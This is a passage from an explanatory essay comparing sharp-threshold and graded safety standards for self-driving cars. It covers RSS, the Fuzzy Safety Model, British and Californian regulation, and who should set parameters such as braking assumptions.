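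Waldron's argument is harder to apply to a self-driving car because it depends on a driver who can understand the word "reasonable" and think about it on the spot. With software, engineers do much of that thinking months earlier. The vague standard can still guide them, for example by prompting them to consider what happens outside schools, but the program they write has to do something definite.

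### Rules that sensible drivers break

Some traffic laws are precise enough to program but would make a car behave badly if it always obeyed them. In a 2018 consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, asked whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge forward through pedestrians. The Law Commission gave the example of a driver who mounts the pavement or crosses a white line to let an emergency vehicle through.

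A programmer could add an exception for ambulances to the rule against driving on the pavement. The exception would need conditions, since the car mustn't mount the pavement if people are on it or if the ambulance could get past anyway. It might also have to cover an unmarked police car, or an ambulance without its siren on. Human drivers manage with the general idea that you make room when it's safe.

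Edging through a crowd of pedestrians is a harder case. When a football crowd spills onto the road, cars creep forward and people step aside. With the values quoted earlier for a standing pedestrian, a car using RSS would have to be able to stay half a metre from each person, so it might not move until the crowd had gone. Human drivers accept some risk to a person who doesn't step aside, but a programmer who let the car go closer would have to accept that risk in writing.

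In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017), Henry Prakken, who studies artificial intelligence and law, found similar problems throughout Dutch traffic law. The rules have exceptions, conflict with one another and depend on common sense. Dutch law also has a general ban on conduct that causes or could cause danger on the road. A programmer who encoded all the specific rules would still have to encode that ban, which can apply even to a driver who has obeyed all the other rules.

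According to the legal news service Out-Law, the software company FiveAI called for a "complete" set of machine-readable driving rules, including when a vehicle may mount the pavement and what it should do when traffic lights fail. A company that has to write the program understandably wants such rules, but open texture makes a complete set unlikely, because somebody would have to foresee every situation.

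### Britain's careful and competent driver

The central standard in Britain's law on self-driving vehicles is unquantified. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself "safely" and "legally". The Act's definitions of these words are also vague. Safe driving must meet "an acceptably safe standard", and legal driving must carry "an acceptably low risk" of breaking traffic law. The second definition leaves some room for a vehicle to mount the pavement to let an ambulance pass.

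The Act also requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, written so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this phrase as the existing legal benchmark for human drivers. Driving below that standard is careless, and driving far below it is dangerous.

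As of December 2026, the Statement is still a draft. The government published it on 17 June in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put a final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

The draft has ten principles and sets no numerical limits. Vehicles should "maintain safe margins" in bad weather, for example, but the draft doesn't say how large a margin is safe. Some people had suggested a target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government decided against one for several reasons:

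- Early fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it.
- Human crash rates vary between types of road, so it is hard to choose a fair comparison.
- Collision figures come in only after the vehicles are on the road, when the decision to authorise them has already been made.

These are reasons against setting a crash target, but not against a formula for following distance, which an examiner could check on a test track before granting authorisation.

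The draft relies instead on behaviour that people can recognise. *Automated vehicles* reports that members of the public in six workshops could readily describe careful and competent driving, though they often found the phrase ambiguous. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter comparison, with a driver good enough to begin training as an examiner. This approach is reasonable, because examiners have long judged without a formula whether learners keep a safe distance, and most people accept their verdicts.

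The standard also has industry support. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology trade body ITS UK, calls the draft a "strong and sensible foundation". Developers had resisted anything higher than "careful and competent" because, they said, nobody could define or measure it. The same complaint applies to "careful and competent", since the government's call for evidence produced no clear definition of the phrase. A draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses much the same wording.

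### The closed freeway

Distance formulas do not cover the incident that led California to bar Waymo from its freeways in November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get round a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

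The first of Britain's draft principles requires vehicles to comply with temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and the eighth requires them to respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. California's Department of Motor Vehicles also relied on a standard with no numerical threshold, so it could act without waiting for somebody to be hurt. It found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into places where people were working.

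The incident is better evidence that RSS is incomplete than that traffic rules should be vague. "Don't drive into a closed lane" is fairly precise, and an engineer could add it to the program. Recognising a closure is harder, because workers set out the cones, signs and parked trucks differently each time, and vague wording doesn't make that easier. Waymo cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the company had recalled nearly 4,000 of them in June to fix the problem. It presumably knew by then what the law required, but its cars did it again.

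The ban stays in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo's nationwide pause affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### What the engineer is supposed to do

Defenders of RSS can reply that engineers want to know before a crash whether their choices are acceptable, which a vague standard doesn't settle. Suppose Waymo accepts that its cars should be more careful outside schools. Someone still has to decide whether that means driving at 25 km/h or 15 km/h.

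A court may take years to rule, and the next court may disagree. Inconsistency is a bigger problem with software than with human drivers. Opposite verdicts on two similar drivers may reflect differences in how they drove, but if juries reach opposite verdicts on the same program in the same situation, the manufacturer can't tell whether to change it. Widen and Koopman accept part of this criticism in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*. They expect that leaving liability to the courts would cause delay and inconsistent results when a person and a computer share the driving, and they propose a statute with definite rules for when responsibility passes from one to the other.

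People also disagree about which human driver should set the standard. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts an "average" driver with a "professional" one, such as a bus driver. Hitting a child near a school might be excusable for an average driver but a failure for a professional. "Reasonable driver" and "careful and competent driver" both rule out the average driver as the standard, but they don't specify how close a robotaxi has to come to the professional.

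The strongest objection to a vague standard seems to be that it lets companies keep their safety thresholds secret. If a regulator sets the RSS parameters, anyone can read them and complain that they are too lax. Under a vague standard, the company chooses its own threshold, so a programmer can in practice make a decision meant for a jury. Outsiders may learn what the threshold was only if somebody is hurt, sues and obtains the company's documents. If the company settles before then, they may never find out.

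Supporters of the vague standard have a good answer to the objection about delay, because both regulators and courts can apply the standard. California's order took effect within days of the closure incident. Supporters could answer the objection about secrecy by proposing that companies be required to publish their thresholds, without the law having to accept those thresholds as good enough. They have a weaker answer for the engineer, who still won't know whether her number is acceptable.

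### Treating the formula as evidence

The two approaches can be combined if courts treat a formula as evidence of care but not proof. US courts already do something like this with technical standards. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported decisions and found that courts consistently resist letting a standard decide a case by itself. Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, examines what this could mean for self-driving cars, where private standards have moved ahead of government rules. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Marchant argues that a manufacturer can cite compliance with a standard in its defence, and an injured person can cite a failure to comply as evidence against the manufacturer.

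Suppose a regulator publishes the values from the worked example, which give a safe distance of 50 m at 90 km/h. If a self-driving car was following at 30 m when it hit the car in front, a court could presume it was too close and ask the manufacturer for an explanation, which might be a good one, such as another car having just cut in. If the gap was 55 m, the manufacturer could point to the formula, but the injured person could still show that the road was icy and that a careful driver would have left more room.

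British drink-driving law already works in much this way, with an alcohol limit alongside the older offence of being unfit to drive. The limit makes common cases easy to decide, and the older offence covers unfit drivers who are within the limit. For following distance, though, breaking the limit shouldn't automatically be an offence, because there may be a good reason for a car to be briefly closer than the limit allows.

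This arrangement gives engineers a minimum to design for, gives the public a number to debate, and leaves courts free to deal with situations like closed freeways and football crowds. Manufacturers would lose the assurance RSS was meant to give them that a car following the rules can never be to blame.

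## The view that safety comes in degrees

With the values from the worked example, RSS requires a gap of about 50.4 m between two cars travelling at 25 m/s. If the gap is a centimetre shorter, the situation counts as dangerous and Mobileye has the car brake, but RSS requires no response if the gap is a centimetre longer.

The harm, however, changes gradually with the gap. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as RSS allows for, and the rear car responds as slowly and gently as RSS permits. If the rear car starts a centimetre too close, it hits the front one at about 1 km/h. If it starts 30 m behind, it hits at 46 km/h. RSS classifies both gaps as dangerous, and both 50.5 m and 500 m as safe. On the view that safety comes in degrees, a model should rate 50.3 m and 50.5 m as similarly safe, and 30 m as much less safe than either.

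### The Fuzzy Safety Model

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built a model driver on this idea. Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, call it the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM). "Fuzzy" means that a situation can be unsafe to any degree between 0 and 1. The model uses two measures of this degree.

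The *proactive* measure covers the danger that the front car might brake hard, as RSS does. It compares the gap d with two distances:

d_far = v_r ρ + v_r² / (2 b_comf) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) + 4 m

d_near = v_r ρ + v_r² / (2 b_max) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) + 2 m

Here b_comf is the rear car's comfortable braking rate and b_max is the hardest it can brake. The other symbols mean the same as in RSS. With a gap of d_far, the rear car could stop in time by braking comfortably, and with d_near it would need its full braking. The measure is 0 beyond d_far and 1 below d_near. In between, it rises in a straight line as the gap shrinks:

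proactive measure = (d_far − d) / (d_far − d_near)

The formulas resemble the RSS safe-distance formula, except that the rear car holds its speed during the response time instead of accelerating. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the 4 m is a 2 m margin included twice.

The *critical* measure covers a more immediate danger, that the rear car will run into the front one even if the front car doesn't brake at all. It applies only when the rear car is faster. For a rear car at a steady speed, the two distances are

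D_far = (v_r − v_f) ρ + (v_r − v_f)² / (2 b_comf)

D_near = (v_r − v_f) ρ + (v_r − v_f)² / (2 b_max)

and the measure again rises from 0 to 1 between them. (If the rear car is already speeding up or slowing down, the model uses the speed it will have after the response time.)

The two measures determine how hard the car brakes. While the critical measure is 0, the braking rate is the proactive measure times b_comf, so it never exceeds the comfortable rate. Once the critical measure is above 0, the braking rate is b_comf plus the critical measure times (b_max − b_comf). As in RSS, the car starts braking after the response time.

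Mattas and colleagues use a response time of 0.75 s, comfortable braking of 3 m/s² and full braking of 6 m/s², and they assume the front car brakes at 7 m/s². For two cars at 25 m/s, d_far is then 82.3 m and d_near is 28.2 m. At a gap of 50 m, the proactive measure is (82.3 − 50) ÷ (82.3 − 28.2), or 0.60, and the car brakes at 1.8 m/s².

The next table compares this with RSS for several gaps. The study sets the RSS response time to 0.75 s, the maximum acceleration to 3 m/s² and both braking rates to 6 m/s², which gives a safe distance of 29.4 m. The last column uses the values from the worked example. Braking rates are in m/s².

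| Gap | Proactive measure | FSM braking | RSS braking, study's values | RSS braking, worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 0 | None | None | None |
| 60 m | 0.41 | 1.2 | None | None |
| 50 m | 0.60 | 1.8 | None | At least 4 |
| 40 m | 0.78 | 2.3 | None | At least 4 |
| 30 m | 0.97 | 2.9 | None | At least 4 |
| 29 m | 0.99 | 3.0 | At least 6 | At least 4 |

Shortening the gap by ten centimetres changes the FSM's braking here by at most 0.006 m/s², which no passenger would notice, but it can make an RSS car go from no braking to braking at 4 or 6 m/s².

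The critical measure stays at 0 throughout the table because the speeds are equal. If the front car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 40 m ahead, the critical measure is 0.47 and the FSM brakes at 4.4 m/s².

### Four model drivers on the same road

Mattas and colleagues compared the FSM and RSS with two model drivers from UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. One follows a rule based on the time to collision and brakes at 6 m/s² when a car cuts in too close. The other represents a "competent and careful" human, who reacts in 0.75 s and then brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if a collision is less than two seconds away.

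The first simulations had cars cutting in at many combinations of speed and distance. The two driver models from the regulation did worse when a car drifted across slowly from a long way ahead, because they braked only in an emergency. RSS and the FSM started braking earlier and avoided more of these crashes. RSS needed slightly less room than the FSM because it braked harder.

RSS also crashed in some cases where a driver who did nothing would have avoided a collision. Suppose a car doing 60 km/h is 22 m behind a car doing 10 km/h in the next lane, and the slow car is drifting toward the fast car's lane at 0.5 m/s. If the sideways gap between them is 1.6 m, the slow car closes it in 3.2 s. If both cars are 5 m long and the fast car keeps its speed, it is completely past in 2.3 s. If it brakes hard instead, it may still be alongside when the slow car arrives. The FSM compares these two times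 before it considers braking, and adds a safety margin of 0.1 s.

This result probably counts against the simulated driver more than against RSS. In the study's version of the rules, a car that stays in its lane must brake if another drifts too close and the sideways gap remains unsafe. Under the original rules, only the drifting car has to respond, unless the other car has an evasive manoeuvre predicted to work.

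When the car in front braked sharply, the FSM and the careful human avoided every crash, while RSS had a few at very high speeds. But each started at its own following distance. At 130 km/h, the study's formulas put the FSM 155 m behind the front car and RSS only 69 m behind, so much of the FSM's success came from a following distance that few people keep. Mattas and colleagues add that RSS would also have avoided these crashes if it had assumed the front car could brake harder.

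In a third set of simulations, the front car swerved away to reveal a stationary obstacle. At motorway speeds, all three drivers given this test crashed in some cases, and grading made no difference because they had nothing to react to until the obstacle appeared.

The study then used drone recordings of real traffic on German motorways. Mattas and colleagues selected the 99 most dangerous cut-ins. None ended in a crash, so a model driver that crashed did worse than the human. To measure how often each model braked for a car that wasn't cutting in, they also tested the models on 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes.

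| Model driver | Crashes in 99 real cut-ins | Pairs in which it braked for a car that stayed in its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | 14 | 0 |
| Competent and careful human | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| FSM | 0 | 15,782 |

In the cut-ins where the regulation's model drivers crashed, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s². They saw the other car coming and slowed down early, which the FSM imitates. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), which uses the same four model drivers, also identifies gentle braking as the FSM's distinguishing feature.

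The FSM braked unnecessarily 20 times as often as RSS, but Mattas and colleagues defend it because it braked less hard. It mostly braked lightly, which a driver behind would much prefer to hard braking. Its pattern was close to that of the real drivers, and it braked hard less often than they did. RSS braked hard nearly every time, and in one case it slowed a car by 25 m/s for no reason.

The comparison is a little unfair to RSS, though. The simulated car holds its speed until the model being tested requires it to brake, and RSS then makes it brake at 6 m/s². The study shows that RSS performs poorly when it controls the car by itself, but Mobileye designed it to supervise an ordinary driving program, which could start slowing the car well before RSS required braking.

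Mattas and colleagues proposed the FSM for an amendment to Regulation No. 157, and the regulation's guidance now includes it as one of two model drivers for deciding which crashes an automated car should be able to avoid. An examiner runs the model through a simulated cut-in, and if the model avoids a crash, the real system should too. The test result is yes or no, but the degrees of safety affect how the model drives, and testers can also use them to find scenarios where a crash is hard but possible to avoid.

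### Turning the RSS margin into a score

RSS can measure degrees of safety without a new model. Hasuo suggests using the margin by which the RSS inequality holds as a safety score. With the worked example's values, a 60 m gap at 25 m/s scores about +10 m, a 50 m gap scores −0.4 m and a 30 m gap scores −20 m. This is better than scoring the gap alone, because a 30 m gap that is too short at 25 m/s is ample at car-park speeds.

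A score for a whole journey has to cover the proper response as well as the gap. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) covers both using *signal temporal logic*, a language for stating what measured quantities must do over time. Its formula for following another car requires the proper response whenever the gap becomes unsafe, with each limit on acceleration or braking as a separate condition.

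Each simple condition in such a formula has a *robustness*, which is how far the measurement is from the limit. If the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more and brakes at 5, the robustness is +1, and if it brakes at 3, the robustness is −1. If two conditions must both hold, their combined robustness is the lower of the two values, and if either is enough, it is the higher. A condition that must always hold gets its lowest value over the whole period. The result is a single score, positive if the car kept the rule and negative if it broke it.

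A score that can be traced to a specific requirement and time is more useful to an engineer than the word "dangerous". In one recording, a car moved into the lane ahead of another, leaving an unsafe gap. The rear car should have braked at 4 m/s² but didn't, and it scored −7.00. The software traced the score to the braking requirement, 6.4 s into the recording. A shortfall of 7 m/s² would mean that the car was accelerating at 3 m/s² when it should have been braking.

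It's harder to compare −7 with another car's −5, because the first number is a shortfall in braking and the second might be a gap that is 5 m too short. Hekmatnejad and colleagues treat the units as abstract when comparing such numbers, and acknowledge that some units could therefore influence the score more than others. They note that converting every condition into a distance would fix this.

Taking the lowest value ignores how long a violation lasts, so a car that is 1 m too close for a moment gets the same score as one that is 1 m too close for an hour. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) describes alternatives that use averages or running totals, each with drawbacks. The score also depends on every RSS parameter. In one busy stretch of traffic, raising the response time from 0.3 s to 2 s increased the number of violations from 90 to 606.

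Engineers can use a score to search for dangerous situations in a simulator. A plain pass doesn't show where to search next, but a drop in the score from +5 to +2 suggests that the search is getting closer to a dangerous situation. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, tried this on a simulated car sharing a three-lane road with two others.

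Hekmatnejad and colleagues began with 1,000 random scenarios. The car broke a simple rule against getting too close to the other cars in 594 of them, and it broke RSS in 229. They discarded as uninformative the 384 scenarios in which the car broke the simple rule but not RSS. In another 19, the car broke RSS without getting too close to the other cars, so a check of the simple rule alone would have missed them.

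When the guided search looked for low RSS scores, only 58 of its 350 scenarios broke RSS, a smaller share than in the random set. When it looked for low scores on the simple rule instead, 594 of 1,000 did. The two searches differed in length, so the comparison isn't clean, but the RSS score seems to have been a poor guide to RSS violations, perhaps because of the mixture of units.

### Weighing risk against progress

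Other researchers grade the risk itself. Fabian Oboril and Kay-Ulrich Scholl proposed an extension called RSS+ in 2021. According to Hasuo, RSS+ adjusts the balance between safety and other aims in advance, whereas ordinary RSS considers only safety and may sacrifice comfort or progress. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024) lists RSS+ among several extensions, including one that combines RSS with a risk map based on physical and psychological factors.

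Oboril and Scholl also contributed to Gassmann, Dey and colleagues (2022), in *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users*, which shows what such a trade-off involves. The system places imaginary vehicles at the edge of what the car can see and applies RSS to them as if they were real. Somebody then has to decide how slowly a hidden vehicle might be moving. From the German motorway recordings, Gassmann and colleagues derived a lowest foreseeable speed for three levels of confidence:

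| Confidence level | Assumed speed of the hidden vehicle | Clear view needed at 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 99.73% | 87 km/h | 90 m |
| 99.99% | 68 km/h | 104 m |
| 99.9999% | 20 km/h | 124 m |

The last column applies the RSS formula with the worked example's values. A car that can see only 100 m round a bend may keep its speed at the first level but must slow down at the other two. Gassmann and colleagues describe this as a balance between the remaining risk and the flow of traffic. Their approach gives "unreasonable" a more definite meaning than RSS does, since a regulator can debate whether one case in 10,000 is too many. Once the regulator has chosen a level, though, the car again uses a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe.

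*Context-aware Risk Assessment and Its Application* (2025) describes a more thoroughly graded approach, which uses RSS distances to calculate a risk index for each direction around the car and adjusts the controls continuously as the index changes. In 220 simulated scenarios, collisions per kilometre fell by 20%. That figure is for the whole index, including the RSS distances, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from grading.

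Grading has a clearer advantage when a car learns to drive by trial and error. If the training program penalizes only collisions, the car learns nothing from a near miss. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) therefore adds a risk penalty, based partly on RSS, that applies before any collision.

### The sharp lines that remain

Someone has to choose the end points and curve of a graded model, and "comfortable" braking is as vague here as it was in RSS. Mattas and colleagues set it at 3 m/s², but the version in Regulation No. 157 uses 4 m/s². For two cars at 25 m/s, the higher value means that braking starts at 56 m instead of 82 m, and that braking at 50 m drops from 1.8 to 0.9 m/s².

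The straight line between the end points is also a choice. If the braking rate rose with the square of the proactive measure, the original model would brake at 1.1 m/s² at 50 m instead of 1.8. RSS has no equivalent choice, so grading safety gives people one more thing to disagree about.

Defenders of grading can reply that it makes small disagreements matter less. If two regulators set d_far ten centimetres apart, their cars will drive almost identically, whereas under RSS a ten-centimetre difference creates a band in which one car brakes firmly and the other doesn't brake at all. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't help with large disagreements, such as the one between 3 and 4 m/s².

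The FSM isn't always smooth, either. Suppose a car doing 25 m/s approaches a stationary one. With the study's values, the proactive measure starts to rise at 127 m, and by 123 m the car is braking at only 0.2 m/s². Just inside that distance the critical measure rises above 0, and the required braking jumps to 3 m/s². The critical measure itself can also jump from 0 to 1 when the rear car is already braking and will soon be the slower of the two, as *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* notes. That happens only when the cars are about a metre apart or less. The jump for a stationary car is more serious, because it occurs in a perfectly ordinary situation, at the end of a traffic jam. (The car can't change its braking instantly, so passengers would feel a quick build-up instead of a jolt.)

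Grading also makes it harder to say who broke the rule. Suppose a car following at 50 m hits the one in front. Under the FSM, the gap was unsafe to degree 0.60. To find the driver at fault, a court would need a cut-off, and a gap just on the wrong side of it would raise the original objection again. A jury could divide the blame by degrees, but 0.60 only shows where the gap falls between the distances needed for comfortable and full braking, not the driver's share of the blame.

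People who use the FSM for other purposes add cut-offs. Mattas and colleagues sort simulated cut-ins into easy, medium and difficult, and count one as difficult if the critical measure goes above 0.9. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) drops the degrees and uses the model's checks to label each situation safe or unsafe.

The utopia result also depends on a sharp line, because each driver must either have responded properly or not. Mattas and colleagues support the FSM with simulations and recorded traffic, which can show that it works well in the cases tested but can't rule out a crash in others.

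The gradual braking proposed in *Vision Zero* keeps the formal guarantees of RSS as long as everyone complies. The safe distance has to be longer because the car brakes gently at first, but it is still a definite distance.

The margin score also retains the rule's exact limit, because its sign shows whether a driver broke the rule, while its size shows by how much. A regulator could treat it the way many countries treat speeding, where the limit is exact but the fine depends on how far over it the driver was. A car 40 cm closer than the safe distance would then have broken the rule, but the violation would require little response.

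## Who sets the parameters

Whoever sets a_max,brake can decide whether a car has broken the rule. With the other values from the worked example, a car following 50 m behind another at 25 m/s is 40 cm too close if a_max,brake is 8 m/s², but has 5 m to spare if it is 7 m/s².

It isn't obvious who should set the parameters. Hasuo writes that their values depend on "traffic laws, regional customs, vehicle specs, etc." Legislatures make traffic laws, drivers create customs by the way they drive, and manufacturers know what their cars can do. These sources can conflict, and the list doesn't rank them.

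### Regulation or local custom

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say regulators should set the parameters, because the parameters determine what each driver may assume about everybody else. They wanted the discussion with regulators to start while companies were still developing self-driving cars.

On a page about its safety methods, Mobileye says engineers can't set the parameter values by themselves. Everyone can agree that a car's cameras failed if they missed a vehicle, but sensible people may disagree about whether the car should have given way at a junction. Mobileye concludes that regulation must define "reasonable risk", as speed limits partly do already, and that regulators in each territory should decide how to balance safety and usefulness.

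Weast, who represented both Intel and Mobileye in work on standards, emphasizes culture more. He writes that cautious driving may mean different things in China and the United States, and that Germans and Italians may disagree about what distance is safe. Engineers can adjust the RSS parameters to match what each society expects.

These two positions are compatible, since an Italian regulator could choose values that suit Italian drivers. But it isn't clear what suiting them would involve. Suppose drivers in some city brake at up to 10 m/s² and follow each other at 30 m when travelling at 90 km/h. A self-driving car that allows for their braking needs a gap of 58 m. To follow at 30 m as they do, it would need an a_max,brake of about 5.25 m/s², roughly half their real maximum. Adapting to the local culture could mean matching a_max,brake to how hard drivers really brake, which makes the car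 more cautious than they are, or choosing a value that reproduces their following distance, which makes it equally reckless.

Intel's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS)*, an undated fact sheet from the years when Intel owned all of Mobileye, advertises that the variables can be tuned for specific countries. But Mobileye has since told investors, in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), that its RSS-based driving policy "does not need to be tailored to specific driving cultures". The filing presents this as a commercial advantage because Mobileye can sell the same system around the world.

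The filing may mean only that the formulas and the program stay the same while the values change. That would fit the earlier statements, but according to the filing, the policy also doesn't rely on "driving culture or local rules". Or Mobileye may use one set of values everywhere. It would then have chosen a single balance between safety and usefulness for the whole world, a choice it says belongs to regulators in each territory.

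### The values inside the cars

RSS is already in cars on sale. SuperVision, Mobileye's system for hands-free driving under a driver's supervision, uses the model to limit its decisions. By the end of 2025, the company had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems to ZEEKR, Polestar and other brands. Each system needs a value for a_max,brake. Mobileye doesn't appear to have published the value it uses, and since no regulator has supplied a full set of values, the company presumably chose its own.

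Car brands make some of the choices too. *The customization crossroads* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) describes a programming platform that divides driving decisions into "when", "what" and "how". At a stop sign, for example, the "when" is the car's approach to the sign and the "what" is braking to a stop. Both are the same for every brand, but each brand chooses how the car brakes, such as early and gently or late and firmly. Brands can vary the "how" by place, road type and weather, and can adjust it in response to customer feedback after the car is on sale. For Chauffeur, a planned system that won't need the driver to watch the road, Mobileye offers brands hundreds of adjustable parameters "within a predefined safety margin".

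This seems to mean that Mobileye sets a minimum and the brands choose how far above it to stay. If the minimum gap at 90 km/h is 50 m, a sporty brand might follow at 52 m and a relaxed one at 70 m. If Mobileye raises a_min,brake from 4 to 6 m/s², the minimum drops to 23 m and the sporty brand can follow at 25 m. Mobileye's minimum therefore affects safety far more than anything the brand can change.

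Some of the brands' choices still affect other people. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a car at a roundabout that could safely either yield or go first, and they leave the decision to the brand. One pushy car makes little difference, but if half the cars in a city came from a pushy brand, everyone else would wait longer at roundabouts. Those drivers never bought the car and have no way to send feedback about it.

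Intel has published a set of values, though not necessarily the ones in Mobileye's products. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* accompanies a free software library that implements RSS. It describes the values as suggestions that are open to discussion and regulation, and explains where most of them came from:

| Parameter | Suggested value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, self-driving car | 1 s | Quicker than a human driver |
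| Response time, other vehicles | 2 s | Common-sense figure for a human driver |
| Maximum acceleration | 3.5 m/s² | Ordinary cars manage 3.4 to 7 m/s² at low speed |
| Minimum braking | 4 m/s² | Rule of thumb from German driving schools |
| Maximum braking | 8 m/s² | Rule of thumb from German driving schools |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 0.2 m/s² | Lets cars drive side by side |
| Minimum sideways braking | 0.8 m/s² | Lets cars drive side by side |

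The two braking rates are the same as in the worked example, but the safe distances are much longer. At 90 km/h Intel's self-driving car needs 89 m instead of 50 m, and a human driver with a two-second response needs 146 m. At 50 km/h the self-driving car needs 41 m, while the customary distance in Germany, according to Intel, is 25 m. Intel acknowledges that the parameters "may require some adjustments to allow reasonable driving".

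The sideways values show how such an adjustment can work. Intel assumes that a car 2 m wide is driving in the middle of a lane 3 m wide, so it has half a metre on each side. If it accelerates sideways at 0.2 m/s² for two seconds, it moves 40 cm, and it moves another 10 cm while braking at 0.8 m/s², which uses up exactly the half metre. Intel's engineers chose these values so that cars could pass each other in neighbouring lanes, rather than by measuring how quickly drivers swerve. With a sideways acceleration of 1.2 m/s², which is quite possible in a real car, the car would need 6 m on each side and nobody could overtake.

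Intel was also uneasy about its figure for maximum braking, since modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s². In *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, Weast compared six models, from a 1996 Honda Civic at 8.2 m/s² to a 2018 Porsche 911 GT3 at 12.6 m/s². All six brake harder than Intel's maximum. Allowing for the Porsche's braking would lengthen the gap in the worked example from 50 to 65 m. Weast asks what value a car should assume as a result, but the slides don't include an answer.

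### How a formal model became a list of assumptions

IEEE, an engineering organisation that publishes technical standards, seemed likely to settle who sets the parameters. Its working group on the decisions of automated vehicles first met in January 2020, with Weast as chair. According to the survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), the group originally planned to write a formal mathematical model, with rules that engineers could prove correct and parameters that each jurisdiction could set. Intel would contribute RSS as the starting point.

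IEEE 2846-2022, the standard published in April 2022, is much more modest. It lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include. For a car following another, the only one is that the front car's braking never exceeds some maximum, which is the same idea as a_max,brake in RSS. For a car driving beside another, the assumptions include limits on the other car's sideways speed, sideways acceleration and response time.

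The standard doesn't prescribe values for these limits. Slides presenting the final draft, published by IEEE (2022), give each limit as a symbol and state that it must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, defined as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Braking at 12 m/s² is technically possible, and people do drive high-performance cars such as Porsches, so somebody still has to decide whether meeting a car that brakes that hard is credible enough to plan for.

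Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, note that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers and doesn't specify how the assumptions should change with a car's operating conditions. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) adds that the standard has no procedure for checking whether a car conforms and doesn't guarantee that two conforming cars will be safe around each other.

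That last gap is serious for RSS because two manufacturers could choose different braking values. Their cars could then collide, just as two human drivers with different ideas of "reasonable" can.

The list is still useful because a company that had never considered whether a cyclist might swerve would have to do so, and a regulator could ask which limit the company had chosen. In 2025 the group approved an amendment, 2846a, which IEEE (2022) describes as adding lane changes and more types of road user. According to its project description, the amendment doesn't prescribe how an automated car should behave in the new situations, so it makes the list longer without setting the numbers.

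### Looking for the numbers

The group's third document, IEEE 3321-2024, was published in April 2025. It is a recommended practice, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. According to IEEE (2025), it covers ways to identify reasonable parameter values for a given situation, update them as the situation develops and check them against "different kinds of performance objectives". A company that wants few crashes and one that wants quick journeys can both use the method, but they will get different values.

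The group also published a free review of 30 earlier documents on how road users move. The figures it collected for pedestrians vary widely. One study found a maximum walking speed of 1.8 m/s and a maximum jogging speed of 4 m/s. The highest figure, for someone running across at a junction, is 12.4 m/s, or about 45 km/h, which is roughly Usain Bolt's top speed. A pedestrian hidden 3 m from a car's path would take 1.7 s to reach it at 1.8 m/s, but only a quarter of a second at 12.4 m/s, before a car with a response time of 0.3 s had started to brake. Few people would expect a driver to plan for the highest figure, but an ordinary teenager running for a bus is much faster than a walker, and the review's data can't determine what maximum speed a car should assume.

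Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to obtain parameter values using the standard's method. They used nearly three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. The recordings cover 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program found every example of each situation and kept the most extreme value.

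These were the highest braking rates for a road user with a car behind:

| Road user in front | Cases | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|
| Car, van or bus | 328 | 2.0 m/s² |
| Cyclist | 132 | 2.5 m/s² |
| Motorcyclist | 17 | 1.9 m/s² |
| Pedestrian | 3 | 1.0 m/s² |

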